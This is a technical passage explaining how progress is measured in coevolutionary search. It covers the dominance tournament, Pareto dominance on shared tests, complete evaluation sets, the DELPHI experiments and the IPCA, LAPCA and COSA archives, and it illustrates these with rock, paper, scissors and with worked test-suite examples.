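| Arrival | First order | Outcome | Second order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Enters as d₁ | Scissors | Enters as d₁ |
| 2 | Paper | Beats rock, enters as d₂ | Paper | Loses to scissors, excluded |
| 3 | Scissors | Beats paper but loses to rock, excluded | Rock | Beats scissors, enters as d₂ |

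Paper finishes on top in the first order and rock in the second, although each move beats one of the others and loses to the other. In both cases the sequence then stops permanently. If rock comes back in the first order, it ties with its earlier copy and loses to paper. A population can therefore cycle through the three moves for thousands of generations without gaining a third level. This makes the dominance tournament more informative than scores against current opponents, which can look like steady success throughout such a cycle.

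But the second level is already misleading, because its move is no better overall than the first. The sequence also omits the one move that beats its top strategy (scissors in the first order, paper in the second), so the sequence alone doesn't reveal this weakness. According to Miconi and Channon, the method treats such excluded strategies as idiosyncratic, like parasites specialized against a supposedly superior host.

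### Stalling when abilities trade off

De Jong raises a more general objection in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*. He starts with an older method by Christopher Rosin, which looks for a first-player strategy that beats every stored second-player strategy, then does the same for the second player, and keeps alternating. With unlimited storage, this guarantees steady progress as long as some strategy beats all the stored opponents. Often no such strategy exists, because getting better at one test means getting worse at another.

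Suppose one system passes only test 1, another passes only test 2, and no system can pass both. Once the method has stored the first system and test 1, it must reject the second system. Every system on the Pareto front is a potential dead end of this kind. De Jong says a similar argument applies to the dominance tournament, which researchers can also use as an archive.

The attackers and defenders from the generation tables show the problem in a tournament, but they need a modified rule because a defence cannot play another defence. The two robot populations played the same game, so they could share a single sequence. Miconi and Channon describe a version for two populations in which a new dominant strategy must beat all the dominant strategies of the other population.

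In the cyclic example, A1 stops only B1 and A2 stops only B2. Suppose each new champion plays the dominant strategies from earlier generations.

| Generation | Defence | Outcome | Attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | Enters | B1 | Enters |
| 2 | A2 | Fails to stop B1, excluded | B2 | Gets past A1, enters |
| 3 | A1 | Fails to stop B2, excluded | B1 | Fails to get past A1, excluded |
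| 4 | A2 | Fails to stop B1, excluded | B2 | Gets past A1, enters again |

The defenders stall at one level. A2 can stop an attack that A1 cannot, but it never enters the sequence because it lacks A1's ability to stop B1. A flat sequence can mean either that the defenders found nothing new or that they lost an old ability each time they gained a new one. Archives that allow trade-offs, covered in a later section, would keep both defences.

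The attackers have the opposite problem. Read literally, the two-population rule gives them another level every second generation for bringing back B2, so their count rises forever even though they use only two attacks. This cannot happen in the original version, where a returning strategy would have to beat its earlier copy. Excluding exact copies would fix this example, but a slightly altered B2 would still count as new.

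Miconi and Channon also object to how much the method discards. It reduces a whole run to a row of marks on a timeline, one for each new dominant strategy. This is much easier to read than a full table, but they doubt that it reflects the course of the run precisely. The tournament starts from one champion per generation, so Bader-Natal and Pollack's complaint that such methods ignore the rest of the population applies to it too.

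A sequence from a single run also cannot show how its strategies would do against strategies from outside that run. The robot duel scores partly avoid this problem, because each top strategy played against the strategies in other runs' sequences.

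## Treating every test as a separate objective

In the dominance tournament, defence A2 never entered the sequence because it could not stop B1, although it stopped an attack that A1 could not. A method that keeps the results for each attack separate need not discard A2. Around 2000, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack, and also Jason Noble and Richard Watson, developed such methods under the name Pareto coevolution. They took the idea from multi-objective optimization, where engineers compare designs on several measures, such as cost and weight. In Pareto coevolution, each test is one of the measures, and a system's evaluation is its whole row in the outcome matrix, without adding the results into a single score.

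Jaśkowski and Krawiec attribute several of coevolution's familiar failures to adding up results from different tests. These failures include cycling and over-specialization, in which systems get better at some things while neglecting others. Keeping the results separate does not guarantee strong play, though. According to Casas, the poker players that Noble and Watson evolved in *Pareto coevolution* (2001) did better than those from an ordinary genetic algorithm but were not remarkably good.

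Keeping test results separate is not always the most accurate way to guide a search. *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* tested four ways of evaluating candidates on a problem small enough to run every possible test. It suggests that the average score, combined with a measure of how informative each test is, may be the most accurate. But the paper measured accuracy partly by correlation with each candidate's fitness over all the tests. This kind of comparison suits scores better, because correlation needs one number per candidate and dominance doesn't provide one.

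### Rock, paper, scissors as three rows

An intransitive game looks quite different when every move is also used as a test. In this table, a win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0.

| Move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Paper | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Paper beats rock and does better than rock in two of the three columns, but rock does better against scissors, so the two are incomparable. The other two pairs are also incomparable. In *Order-theoretic Analysis of Coevolution Problems*, Bucci and Pollack propose the non-dominated set as the solution to such problems. Their slide *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* gives all three moves as the solution here.

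The cycle of wins has therefore not become a cycle of dominance, and it never can as long as the tests stay the same. Suppose a dominates b and b dominates c on a set of tests T. Then for every test t in T,

G(a, t) ≥ G(b, t) ≥ G(c, t).

If a dominates b and b dominates c, then a dominates c, whatever the rules of the game. On every test, a does at least as well as b, and b does at least as well as c. On at least one test a does strictly better than b, so it also does strictly better than c on that test. For pass/fail tests, Jaśkowski and Krawiec put the argument in terms of sets: if b passes everything that c passes, and a passes everything that b passes, then a passes everything that c passes.

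All the comparisons must use the same tests, because otherwise dominance can form a cycle. Suppose someone compares each pair of moves using only those two moves as tests. Against rock and paper, paper scores 1 and ½ while rock scores ½ and 0, so paper dominates rock. By the same reasoning, scissors dominates paper on the tests paper and scissors, and rock dominates scissors on the tests scissors and rock. Each verdict is correct for its own pair of tests, but together the three form a cycle again. A developer who compares each release with the previous one, on whatever tests are current, can report that every release dominates the last and still end up back at the version it started with.

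*Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, the predator and prey study of January 2025, states that the domination criterion works for transitive problems, where an agent that outperforms B also outperforms every agent that B outperforms. If "outperforms" means winning a direct match, this limit applies to the dominance tournament. It does not apply to Pareto dominance on shared tests, which is transitive in any game.

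A more practical reason to avoid the criterion in intransitive games is that few systems dominate each other there, so a rule that discards only dominated systems may find nothing to discard when an archive is full. The study's Maxsolve∗ algorithm avoids this by using ten period averages as its objectives in place of thousands of separate ones. This is still a dominance rule, and it is transitive for the same reason as before, but it loses detail. If each period contained rock, paper and scissors in equal numbers, all three moves would average ½ in every period. The rule discards a robot when another does equally well in every period, so it could discard rock, the only move that beats scissors.

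### Adding and removing tests

A test makes a distinction between two systems when it gives one a better outcome than the other. The Pareto relation between systems a and b depends only on whether a does better than b on any test in the set, and whether b does better than a on any. Adding tests can change either answer from no to yes but never from yes to no, and removing tests can only do the opposite.

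| Does a do better on some test? | Does b? | Relation | Possible after adding tests | Possible after removing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Same results | Anything | Same results |
| Yes | No | a dominates b | a dominates b, or incomparable | a dominates b, or same results |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable | Incomparable | Anything |

Adding tests can end a dominance relation but cannot reverse it. Incomparability lasts as long as the tests that caused it remain in the set. Removing tests can turn incomparability into dominance in either direction, depending on which ones are removed.

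The releases M1, M2 and M3 from the first section show how this works in a revision. M1 passes only t1 and t2, M2 passes t1, t2, t3 and t6, and M3 passes every test except t1.

On version 1 of the suite, which contains t1 to t4, M3 is incomparable with both earlier releases because they pass t1 and M3 fails it. On version 2, which contains t2 to t6, M3 dominates M2 and M2 dominates M1. This change comes entirely from dropping t1. The new tests don't affect dominance, since t5 gives the same results as t4, and t6 the same results as t3. They do affect the scores. M2 scores 60% on version 2, but would score 67% without t5 and t6.

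If the maintainers later put t1 back, M3 and M2 become incomparable again, and adding more tests cannot restore M3's dominance. Because a single test can rule out dominance, dominance becomes rarer as a suite grows.

Reversing which system dominates requires both removing tests and adding new ones. For example, M2 dominates M3 on t1 alone, while M3 dominates M2 on t4 and t5. Two test sets with nothing in common can thus produce opposite results for the same two systems, without an error in either. M3 cannot dominate M2 on the new suite if even one test on which M2 does better remains from the old one.

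### Duplicates and changes of scale

Copying a test never changes a Pareto comparison, because the copy gives the same results as the original, but it can change a ranking by average score. Over all six tests, M3 passes five and M2 passes four. With one extra copy of t1, each passes five out of seven, and with a second, M2 leads by six passes to five. Anyone who chooses how many near-identical versions of a task to put in a suite is also choosing how much that task counts toward the average, perhaps without meaning to.

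Jaśkowski and Krawiec therefore merge two tests when every system in the outcome matrix gets the same result on both, which loses nothing important about the game. For M1, M2 and M3, t3 could be merged with t6, and t4 with t5. But these mergers are safe only for those three systems, because a later release might pass t4 and fail t5.

For tests with graded results, changing the scale also doesn't affect dominance, as long as better results stay better and ties stay ties. Suppose system a gets 90 and 10 out of 100 on two tests, for an average of 50, and system b gets 40 and 50, for an average of 45. Teachers sometimes raise low marks by taking the square root and multiplying by ten, which turns a's marks into about 95 and 32 and b's into about 63 and 71. Now b has the higher average, 67 against 63. The two systems are incomparable both before and after the change, because a does better on the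 first test and b does better on the second.

Two common operations do change which systems dominate others. The first is setting a pass mark. If the pass mark is 60, scores of 62 and 95 both count simply as passes. Like removing a test, this can make one of two incomparable systems dominate the other. The second is averaging tests within each category and then applying dominance to the category averages. If t1, t4 and t5 make up one category, M2 scores 33% in it and M3 scores 67%. M3 then dominates M2 on a table of categories, and the category average hides M3's failure on t1 as well as any overall average would.

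### Complete evaluation sets

Since every verdict depends on distinctions, a suite only needs enough tests to make all of them. De Jong and Pollack combined Ficici's notion of a distinction with Christopher Rosin's earlier idea of a complete set of tests to define a complete evaluation set. A set of tests E is complete for a group of systems if, for every two systems a and b in the group,

if G(a, t) > G(b, t) for some possible test t, then G(a, e) > G(b, e) for some test e in E.

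Suppose t1 to t6 are all the possible tests. The three releases make six ordered pairs.

| Does better | Does worse | Tests that make this distinction |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | M2 | None |
| M1 | M3 | t1 |
| M2 | M1 | t3, t6 |
| M2 | M3 | t1 |
| M3 | M1 | t3, t4, t5, t6 |
| M3 | M2 | t4, t5 |

A complete set must include at least one test from every row that lists any. The set {t1, t3, t4} does this. No set of two tests can, because two of the rows list only t1, M2's advantage over M1 requires t3 or t6, and M3's advantage over M2 requires t4 or t5. Version 1 is complete because it contains t1, t3 and t4. Version 2 has five tests but is incomplete, because without t1 it misses both distinctions in which M3 does worse.

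One system dominates another on a complete set of tests exactly when it does so on all possible tests, because the two questions in the previous table (does a do better anywhere, and does b?) have the same answers for both. This requires no assumption about what the tests measure. A complete set would therefore settle claims about global dominance that a sample of opponents leaves open.

A set of tests that is complete for some systems may not be complete once another is added. M1, M2 and M3 all pass t2, so it doesn't distinguish between them, and a maintainer might drop it as too easy. The remaining tests, {t1, t3, t4}, are still complete for those three releases. Suppose the next release, M4, passes every test except t2. On {t1, t3, t4}, M4 dominates all three earlier releases. With t2 included, it is incomparable with each of them, because it has lost an ability they all had.

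### From test results to underlying qualities

People usually care about test results because of the abilities behind them. Jaśkowski and Krawiec suggest that in chess these might include controlling the centre of the board, using knights and playing endgames. De Jong and Pollack call such abilities underlying objectives and write aᵢ for the amount of ability i that system a has. If we could observe these amounts directly, the ideal evaluation would compare systems by Pareto dominance on them.

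Nobody can observe them, so test results have to stand in. The link between the two is De Jong and Pollack's condition from the first section, that some possible test must show every real improvement and none may show a false one. Formally, this interaction requirement is that for every two systems a and b,

aᵢ > bᵢ for some quality i if and only if G(a, t) > G(b, t) for some possible test t.

A test need not measure one quality at a time, and nobody has to know how many qualities there are.

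Their equivalence theorem states that if the interaction requirement holds, one system in the group dominates another on a complete evaluation set exactly when it dominates the other on the underlying qualities.

Suppose first that a dominates b on the complete set.

1. Assume that b has more of some quality than a. By the interaction requirement, b does better than a on some possible test.
2. Because the set is complete, b also does better than a on some test in the set. This contradicts a's dominance, so a has at least as much of every quality as b.
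3. Dominance also means that a does better than b on at least one test in the set. By the interaction requirement, a has more of some quality. So a dominates b on the qualities.

Now suppose that a dominates b on the qualities.

1. Assume that b does better than a on some possible test. By the interaction requirement, b has more of some quality, which contradicts a's dominance. So a does at least as well as b on every possible test, including those in the set.
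2. Since a has more of some quality, it does better than b on some possible test.
3. Because the set is complete, a also does better than b on some test in the set. So a dominates b on the set.

The theorem thus lets us rank systems by qualities that nobody has identified. Dominance shows that one system is better than another, but not by how much or in which quality.

### How many tests a complete set needs

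For n systems there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different systems, and one test per pair is always enough to make every distinction that the full set of tests can make. A group of 100 systems therefore never needs more than 9,900 tests, even if there are infinitely many possible tests. De Jong and Pollack give the limit as n², which also counts the pairing of each system with itself. Usually far fewer tests are needed, because one test can make many distinctions. If k of the n systems pass a pass/fail test, that test makes k(n − k) distinctions. With 100 systems, this is 2,500 when half of them pass and zero when all of them do.

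The limit doesn't show how to find the tests. De Jong and Pollack describe a procedure that works in principle. It fills in a grid with one cell for each ordered pair of systems, generates tests at random so that every possible test has some chance of appearing, and keeps any test that fills an empty cell. Each test it keeps fills at least one cell, so it keeps at most n(n − 1) tests, and in the long run these make every possible distinction. But no one can tell whether a cell is empty because no test could fill it or because the right test hasn't appeared yet, so no one can tell when the set is complete.

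### The DELPHI experiments

De Jong and Pollack built a practical algorithm on this idea, called DELPHI ("Dominance-based Evaluation of Learners on Pareto-Hillclimbing Individuals"). It uses dominance to compare both systems and tests. A system's objectives are its results on the current tests. A test's objectives are the ordered pairs of current systems, and the test scores 1 on a pair if the first system does better than the second on that test, and 0 otherwise.

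A new system may enter the population only by replacing an existing system that it dominates. In early trials, De Jong and Pollack found that accepting systems that were merely non-dominated could make the population worse. A new test may replace only its parent, the test it was mutated from, and only if it dominates that parent, meaning that it makes every distinction the parent makes and at least one more.

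The algorithm was tested on variants of the numbers game, which Watson and Pollack (2001) introduced in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*. Systems and tests are both lists of numbers, and each number represents one underlying quality. The algorithm receives only a pass or fail result, which was decided in one of two ways.

- In compare-on-all, a system passes a test if each of its numbers is at least as high as the test's number in the same position.
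- In compare-on-one, only the position of the test's highest number counts, and the system passes if its number there is at least as high.

The system (2, 8) fails the test (3, 7) in compare-on-all, because 2 is less than 3, but passes it in compare-on-one, where only the 7 matters. The system (5, 8) passes the test in both.

Both games meet the interaction requirement. Suppose a has a higher number than b in some position. In compare-on-one, a passes and b fails a test that has a's number in that position and lower numbers everywhere else. In compare-on-all, a passes and b fails a test identical to a. Conversely, in either game, a system can pass a test that another fails only if it has a higher number than the other in at least one position.

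Compare-on-one is the harder game because each test checks only one dimension. If every surviving test has its highest number in the first dimension, systems can improve in that dimension and get worse in all the others without failing any more tests. To detect this, De Jong and Pollack measured progress by a system's lowest number, which keeps rising only if all dimensions improve.

De Jong and Pollack used populations of 50 systems and 50 tests, and added 50 new systems and 50 new tests each generation before selection. Each mutation changed two randomly chosen numbers. They ran versions with two and five dimensions, with and without a bias toward lowering the numbers, and reported results for the easiest and the hardest, averaged over 100 runs. In the biased versions, each number changed by a random amount between −0.15 and +0.05, so it had a one in four chance of rising. Of the mutations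 that raised at least one number, 86% lowered another, typically by more.

The easiest problem was two-dimensional compare-on-all without the bias. On this problem, DELPHI was compared with five competitive methods, which used the match results to evaluate tests as well as systems. One selected by average score, and the other four used some form of dominance. All five made some progress, but DELPHI made more, and at a very constant rate.

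De Jong and Pollack compared DELPHI with three altered versions of it on the hardest variant, five-dimensional compare-on-one with the bias. All four methods evaluated systems by their results on each test separately, and tests by the distinctions they made between systems.

| Rule for a new system | Rule for a new test | Lasting progress on all five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Dominates any existing system | Dominates its own parent (DELPHI) | Yes |
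| Dominates its own parent | Dominates its own parent | Yes |
| Dominates any existing system | Dominates any existing test | No |
| Dominates any existing system | Earns credit for distinctions, shared with other tests that make them | No |

The two methods without the parent rule for tests over-specialized, and their lowest numbers fell. So treating tests as objectives was not enough by itself. This is probably because a test can be useless now and necessary later, like t2 in the example of M4. If a test for the fourth dimension can't detect any difference between the current systems, any test that does detect one dominates it. Once the last tests for the fourth dimension are gone, the systems can get worse on it unnoticed. Under the parent rule, only a test's own offspring can displace it, so a line of tests can survive while it is useless.

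The experiment gives less support to the claim that dominance is better than averaging. The only method that used averages was tested in the easiest variant, where it also made progress. In the hardest variant, every method used dominance to choose systems, and whether they succeeded depended on their rule for choosing tests.

De Jong and Pollack also checked that DELPHI's success didn't depend on each number being a quality. They rotated the axes of a two-dimensional compare-on-one game by 30 degrees, so that each quality became a mixture of both numbers. The tests still lined up approximately with the new qualities, and the systems improved evenly in both.

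They considered the strict rule for systems sufficient when a single best solution exists. Where abilities trade off, de Jong's objection to the dominance tournament can also be raised against strict rules, and DELPHI fails on a version of the game with discrete values, which the section on archives covers.

### When a result does not reflect quality

The interaction requirement can fail in either direction, with different consequences. In one case, a system has some quality that no test of the existing kind can reveal. M3 might be worse than M2 in that quality and still dominate it on every such test. Adding more tests of the same kind cannot help, because even a complete set would miss the difference. Detecting it requires a new kind of test, such as one that observes a program over weeks if the existing ones last for minutes.

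A test can also fail in the opposite way, by giving a worse system the better result. Suppose that a seventh test, t7, has a mistake in its answer key, and that only M1 gives the mistaken answer. M2 dominated M1 before t7 was added, but now the two are incomparable. Such an error barely changes the average over a large suite (one wrong test in a thousand moves a score by a tenth of a percentage point), but under dominance it is enough to block a true claim of improvement. If two systems are really equal, one faulty test can also make one of them appear dominant.

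Searching for a complete set makes this worse, because a complete set must by definition make every distinction that any possible test makes, including the false ones. Here, t7 is the only test on which M1 does better than M2, so it fills an empty cell in the grid and the procedure keeps it. Chance can also add false distinctions when results vary from run to run. The definitions assume that G(a, t) has one fixed value, so if a single lucky pass is recorded as that value, it is treated the same as a real distinction.

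Faulty tests are easy to look for because the matrix shows which results a comparison depends on. M3 fails to dominate M2 on the six original tests only because of t1. Evaluators can rerun t1 and check its answer key before concluding that M3 has lost an ability.

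## Archives that keep old abilities from being lost

A coevolutionary search produces far more systems and tests than researchers can keep running, so they store a selection in an archive. Most archives hold the best systems of past generations, and new systems play a sample of them. De Jong objects that this selects opponents by how well they play, when tests should be valued for how much they reveal about other systems. He also objects that such an archive does not guarantee progress. In 2004 he tried to find what an archive can discard without losing an ability.

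### How a discarded test hides a loss

One natural rule is for the archive to keep the systems that no other system Pareto-dominates and the tests that no other test Pareto-dominates. A test does better against a system when it makes that system fail. De Jong uses an example with two tests to show that this rule is unsafe.

Suppose system P passes test A but fails test B. P is the only system so far, so B dominates A and the archive discards A. Then a system Q arrives that passes B but fails A. Q dominates P on B, the only test left, and replaces it. The archive now has no system that passes A and no test that would reveal the loss. If the archive had kept both tests, P and Q would have been incomparable and both would have stayed.

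De Jong considers giving the archive some slack by keeping more than the first layer of systems. The second layer contains the systems that become non-dominated when the first is set aside, and further layers are defined in the same way. The archive also keeps the tests that distinguish systems in different layers and those that show that two systems in the same layer differ. However, for any fixed number of layers, he can construct a sequence of arrivals that causes a loss.

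With two layers, five systems are enough. System 1 passes only test 1, system 2 passes tests 1 and 2, and system 3 passes tests 1, 2 and 3. System 4 arrives later and passes tests 3 and 4, then system 5 passes tests 4 and 5. Systems 4 and 5 fail test 1.

| Arrivals | Systems kept | Tests kept | Kept systems that pass test 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems 1 to 3, tests 1 to 3 | 3 and 2 | 3 | 3 and 2 |
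| System 4, test 4 | 4 and 3 | 4 | 3 |
| System 5, test 5 | 5 and 4 | 5 | None |

System 1 is in the third layer, so the archive drops it first. The two remaining systems both pass test 1, so the test no longer distinguishes between them and the archive drops it too. Newcomers that fail test 1 can then push out the systems that pass it. With ten layers, this takes ten newcomers instead of two.

### Progress as a growing collection of test sets

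To say exactly what an archive must not lose, de Jong assumes that every test is pass/fail. A system solves a set of tests if it passes every test in the set. Write Lₜ and Tₜ for the systems and tests stored at step t. Progress is monotonic if, for every step t and every later step u,

- whenever one system in Lₜ solves a set of tests from Tₜ, one system in Lᵤ also solves that set, and
- there is some set of tests from Tᵤ that a system in Lᵤ solves and no system in Lₜ did.

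The first condition rules out regress, and the second requires that something has actually improved.

If the definition counted single tests instead of sets of tests, an archive could replace a system that passes both A and B with two specialists, one for each. In the first section's example, release M2 passes four of the six tests, so it solves 2⁴ = 16 sets, including the empty one. Release M3 passes five and solves 2⁵ = 32. They share eight sets, so an archive that holds both releases solves 40. If M3 replaced M2, the archive would lose eight sets, all containing t1.

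These conditions apply to the archive as a whole, so its newest system may lack an old ability as long as another stored system has it.

### The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive

De Jong's Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (IPCA) meets this definition without keeping every system and test. A separate search process, the generator, produces new systems and tests, which the archive accepts or rejects. Each round has four steps.

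1. The archive removes every stored system that another stored system dominates on the stored tests.
2. The generator supplies new systems and new tests.
3. The archive accepts the new tests that it needs in order to recognize a new system as useful. If a stored system dominates or exactly matches a newcomer on the stored tests, but none does once certain new tests count as well, the archive stores enough of those tests to show this. It also stores a new test that defeats a newcomer if no stored test does.
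4. The archive accepts a new system if no stored system dominates it and none has the same results on every stored test.

No step removes a test. In the following run, one new system arrives each round. The last three columns show the archive after it has removed every dominated system.

| Round | New system | Tests it passes | New test | Stored tests | Stored systems | Non-empty sets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
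| 1 | P1 | None | A | A | P1 | None |
| 2 | P2 | A, C | B | A, B | P2 | {A} |
| 3 | P3 | B | C | A, B | P2, P3 | {A}, {B} |
| 4 | P4 | A, B | None | A, B | P4 | {A}, {B}, {A, B} |

In round 1 the archive is empty, so P1 enters. Test A defeats P1 and no stored test does, so A enters as well. In round 2, P2 replaces P1 because it passes A, which P1 fails. Test B enters because it is the first to defeat P2.

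Round 3 repeats the situation where the earlier rule failed, with P2 and P3 in place of P and Q. This time A is still in the archive, so P2 and P3 are incomparable and both stay. Test C does not enter the archive, because P3 is useful without it and already fails a stored test. In round 4, P4 passes both stored tests and replaces both specialists.

### The proof

It is enough to check one step at a time. For the first condition, suppose a stored system L solves some set of stored tests. If L stays, the condition still holds. The archive removes L only if another stored system dominates it, and that system passes every stored test that L passes, including those in the set. De Jong's proof stops there, but the archive might remove the second system too, which happens only if a third system dominates it. Dominance is transitive and the archive is finite, so this chain of systems ends at one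 that stays and solves the set.

This argument works because the archive never removes a test. In the two-test example, Q could replace P only because A, the test on which Q did worse than P, was no longer in use.

For the second condition, the archive counts a new step only when it has accepted a new system, N. Let S be the set of stored tests that N passes, including any new ones. We have to show that no older system in the archive passes every test in S.

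One step of the argument in De Jong's appendix is invalid as written. The archive rejects newcomers whose results match a stored system's, so N must differ from each older system on some stored test. De Jong assumes that if an older system solved S, this test would be in S, which would be a contradiction because both systems pass everything in S. But the test may be outside S. If N passes only A and an older system passes A and B, their results differ, yet the older system solves S = {A}.

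The archive's other entry condition fixes the proof. Suppose an older system solves S. Its results match N's if it fails every stored test outside S, and it dominates N if it passes any of them. The archive would have rejected N in either case, so no older system solves S. By the first condition, some stored system solves S at every later step, so the result holds for any number of steps, not just one.

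### Tests that never entered the archive

P2 could pass test C, but after round 4 no stored system can. The proof still holds, because it covers only sets of stored tests, and C was never stored. The generator produced C in round 3, while P2 was in the archive. If the archive had kept C then, P2 and P4 would have been incomparable and P2 would have stayed.

De Jong mentions that keeping every system and every test would also guarantee progress, but would generally take too many resources. Keeping everything would have saved the ability to pass C, but it would not help with an ability that no generated test has revealed. Two systems that differ only in that ability have identical results, so IPCA keeps whichever arrived first.

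A newcomer can also be lost in this way, because the archive evaluates it only on the tests available when it arrives and does not keep it for later evaluation if it is rejected. De Jong says that if there are finitely many systems and tests, and the generator can produce each with non-zero probability, the archive will eventually reach the Pareto front over all possible tests. This requires the right tests to arrive together with the system. Suppose two stored systems each dominate a newcomer, and showing its advantage over each requires a different new test. If the generator supplies only one test per round, the newcomer may never be accepted, because with either test alone, one of the stored systems still dominates it.

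*A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* says that archive guarantees depend on a sufficiently diverse supply of new individuals. It adds that nobody had bounded how fast the stored solution improves, so reaching a given accuracy might take infeasibly long.

Wrong results can do lasting damage in such an archive. A newcomer that passes a test by luck may replace an older system, which is then no longer available for a rerun. A test with a wrong answer key stays in the archive permanently.

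### The experiment with discrete values

De Jong tested IPCA on a three-dimensional version of the compare-on-one game, in which a system and a test are compared only on the dimension where the test's number is highest. He made the game harder by rounding all numbers down to a multiple of 0.25 before each match. A system with the numbers (0.23, 0.30, 0.47) plays as (0, 0.25, 0.25) but passes its exact numbers on to its offspring. Mutation added a random amount between −0.15 and 0.10, so it was more likely to lower a number than to raise it.

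Rounding hides small improvements. Suppose a system's exact value in some dimension is 0.26. One mutation can raise it to at most 0.36, which is still rounded down to 0.25 in play. DELPHI, the algorithm from the previous section, accepts a new system only if it dominates an existing one, so it rejects this offspring and starts again from 0.26. Reaching the next level, 0.5, would take a single mutation of at least 0.24, and no mutation is that large.

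IPCA's archive also rejects the offspring with 0.36, because its results match its parent's. But the generator has its own populations of ten systems and ten tests, and it replaces their weakest members with randomly chosen newcomers that needn't be better in every respect. Improvements that don't show up in the results can accumulate there until one changes a result, and then the archive can accept the system. The generator took a parent from the archive one time in ten.

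De Jong again measured progress by a system's lowest number, and he averaged the results over 50 runs of 10,000 generations each.

| Method | Original game | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| DELPHI | Steady progress, faster than IPCA | No lasting progress, even with crossover |
| IPCA | Steady progress | Steady progress |
| IPCA's generator without the archive | – | Quick regress |
| Systems and tests compete, no archive | – | Quick regress |

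Crossover, which combines the numbers of two parents, produced half of the generator's offspring, so de Jong also tried DELPHI with crossover to rule it out as the cause of the difference. The generator without the archive is the most informative control. It explored in the same way and still got worse, so exploration alone cannot explain IPCA's success.

The number of stored systems stayed small, but the number of stored tests kept growing. De Jong plotted progress by generation, which hides the extra work of evaluating new systems against more and more tests.

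### Cutting the archive down

De Jong tried to limit the growth with the Layered Pareto-Coevolution Archive (LAPCA), which uses the layers described above. It keeps a chosen number of layers, plus enough tests to preserve every available distinction between systems in the same or neighbouring layers. His counterexample shows that LAPCA cannot guarantee monotonic progress, but he reported sustained progress on the game with rounding, using small and stable archives.

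Jaśkowski and Krawiec got a less favourable result in 2010, when they compared IPCA and LAPCA with their own Coordinate System Archive (COSA) on compare-on-one without rounding. They gave each method a budget of one million games instead of a fixed number of generations, so the bigger its archive grew, the fewer generations it could complete.

| Average generations completed | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
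|---|---|---|---|
| COSA | 981 | 928 | 706 |
| IPCA | 408 | 344 | 345 |
| LAPCA, 3 layers | 915 | 381 | 105 |
| LAPCA, 5 layers | 763 | 133 | 59 |
| LAPCA, 10 layers | 488 | 51 | 41 |

With two dimensions, all three versions of LAPCA raised the lowest number faster than IPCA did, but with three, IPCA did better than all of them. With five, neither method made substantial progress. LAPCA's losses surprised Jaśkowski and Krawiec, because de Jong had found in 2007 that LAPCA did better than IPCA on a similar problem. They suspect that LAPCA's layers filled up with non-dominated systems because their search used no crossover, but they did not test this explanation.

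COSA made the most progress in every case, although its inventors don't claim that it guarantees monotonic progress. It arranges the tests in chains, so that any system that fails one test in a chain also fails all the harder ones. It then tries to keep one test from each chain, choosing tests that a single system can pass together, and adds the few it needs to tell the non-dominated systems apart. When several systems have the same results, it keeps the oldest, because mutation does more harm than good and the newer ones are likely to be worse in ways the tests don't show.

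These results are averages of only ten runs on a game designed to have separate dimensions, which suits a method built to find them. Jaśkowski and Krawiec leave open whether real problems resemble this game. Still, IPCA's guarantee was of little practical use in five dimensions, because IPCA kept its stored abilities but hardly improved the weakest one within the budget.

### Guarantees for other solution concepts

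What an archive has to keep depends on what counts as a solution. In *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution* (2005), Ficici imagines an algorithm that stores everything it discovers and reports its best solution from time to time. Ficici concludes that the quality of these reports can fall when the solution is the highest average score, but not when it is a Nash equilibrium or, under certain conditions, the Pareto front.

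An average can mislead even an algorithm that never forgets a system or a test. Suppose there are five possible tests. System X passes the first two and system Y passes the other three, so their true averages are 40% and 60%. An algorithm that has both systems but has discovered only the third test reports Y. When it discovers the first two tests, X leads by two passes to one, so the algorithm reports X, and the true average of its answer falls from 60% to 40%.

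If the solution is the Pareto front, the same algorithm first reports Y alone and then both systems, because new tests cannot cancel Y's advantage on the earlier ones. A new test can remove a system from the front only if another system had the same results on all earlier tests and does better on the new one.

The archives differ accordingly:

| Archive | Solution | Guarantee | Storage required |
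|---|---|---|---|
| Rosin's covering algorithm | A strategy that beats all opposing strategies | Monotonic progress, if such a strategy exists | Unlimited |
| Nash memory | Nash equilibrium | Monotonic progress in symmetric games | Unlimited |
| IPCA | Pareto front | Monotonic progress on stored tests | Unlimited for tests |
| LAPCA | Pareto front, plus lower layers | None | Chosen number of layers and the tests that separate them |
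| MaxSolve | Highest average score | Monotonic progress | The tests used for the average |

Rosin's covering algorithm has the strictest requirements for the problem, and it stalls when gaining one ability means losing another, as explained in the section on the dominance tournament.

*A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* (Ficici and Pollack, 2003) presents a memory that stores strategies so that useful ones aren't forgotten, and represents the solution as a mixture of strategies. De Jong describes this Nash memory as two sets, N for the strategies in the current mixture and M for others that may be needed again.

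Rock, paper, scissors shows why M matters. Suppose the search finds rock and then paper. Paper beats rock, so N contains only paper, and rock moves to M. When the search then finds scissors, the memory can combine all three moves in equal parts, and no move beats this mixture. Without rock, scissors would be the best answer to the moves still in memory. If the memory then dropped paper too, rediscovering rock would restart the cycle. The guarantee therefore fails if M has a size limit and the memory has to discard strategies.

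A Nash equilibrium can involve far fewer strategies than the Pareto front, which saves computation. But De Jong cautions that a game can have many equilibria, some of which may consist of dominated strategies, so reaching one doesn't ensure the highest possible results.

The original Nash memory works only for symmetric games, where both sides choose from the same strategies. This excludes most cases where systems and tests are different kinds of thing. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis extended the guarantee to these cases in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (2006). Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues later applied the extended method to generative adversarial networks, where one neural network generates artificial data and another tries to tell it from real data. They report that the method was less prone to mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of output,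 and that its results were harder to exploit. Progress is monotonic here, but the guarantee is convergence to a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, so the search for better strategies has limits.

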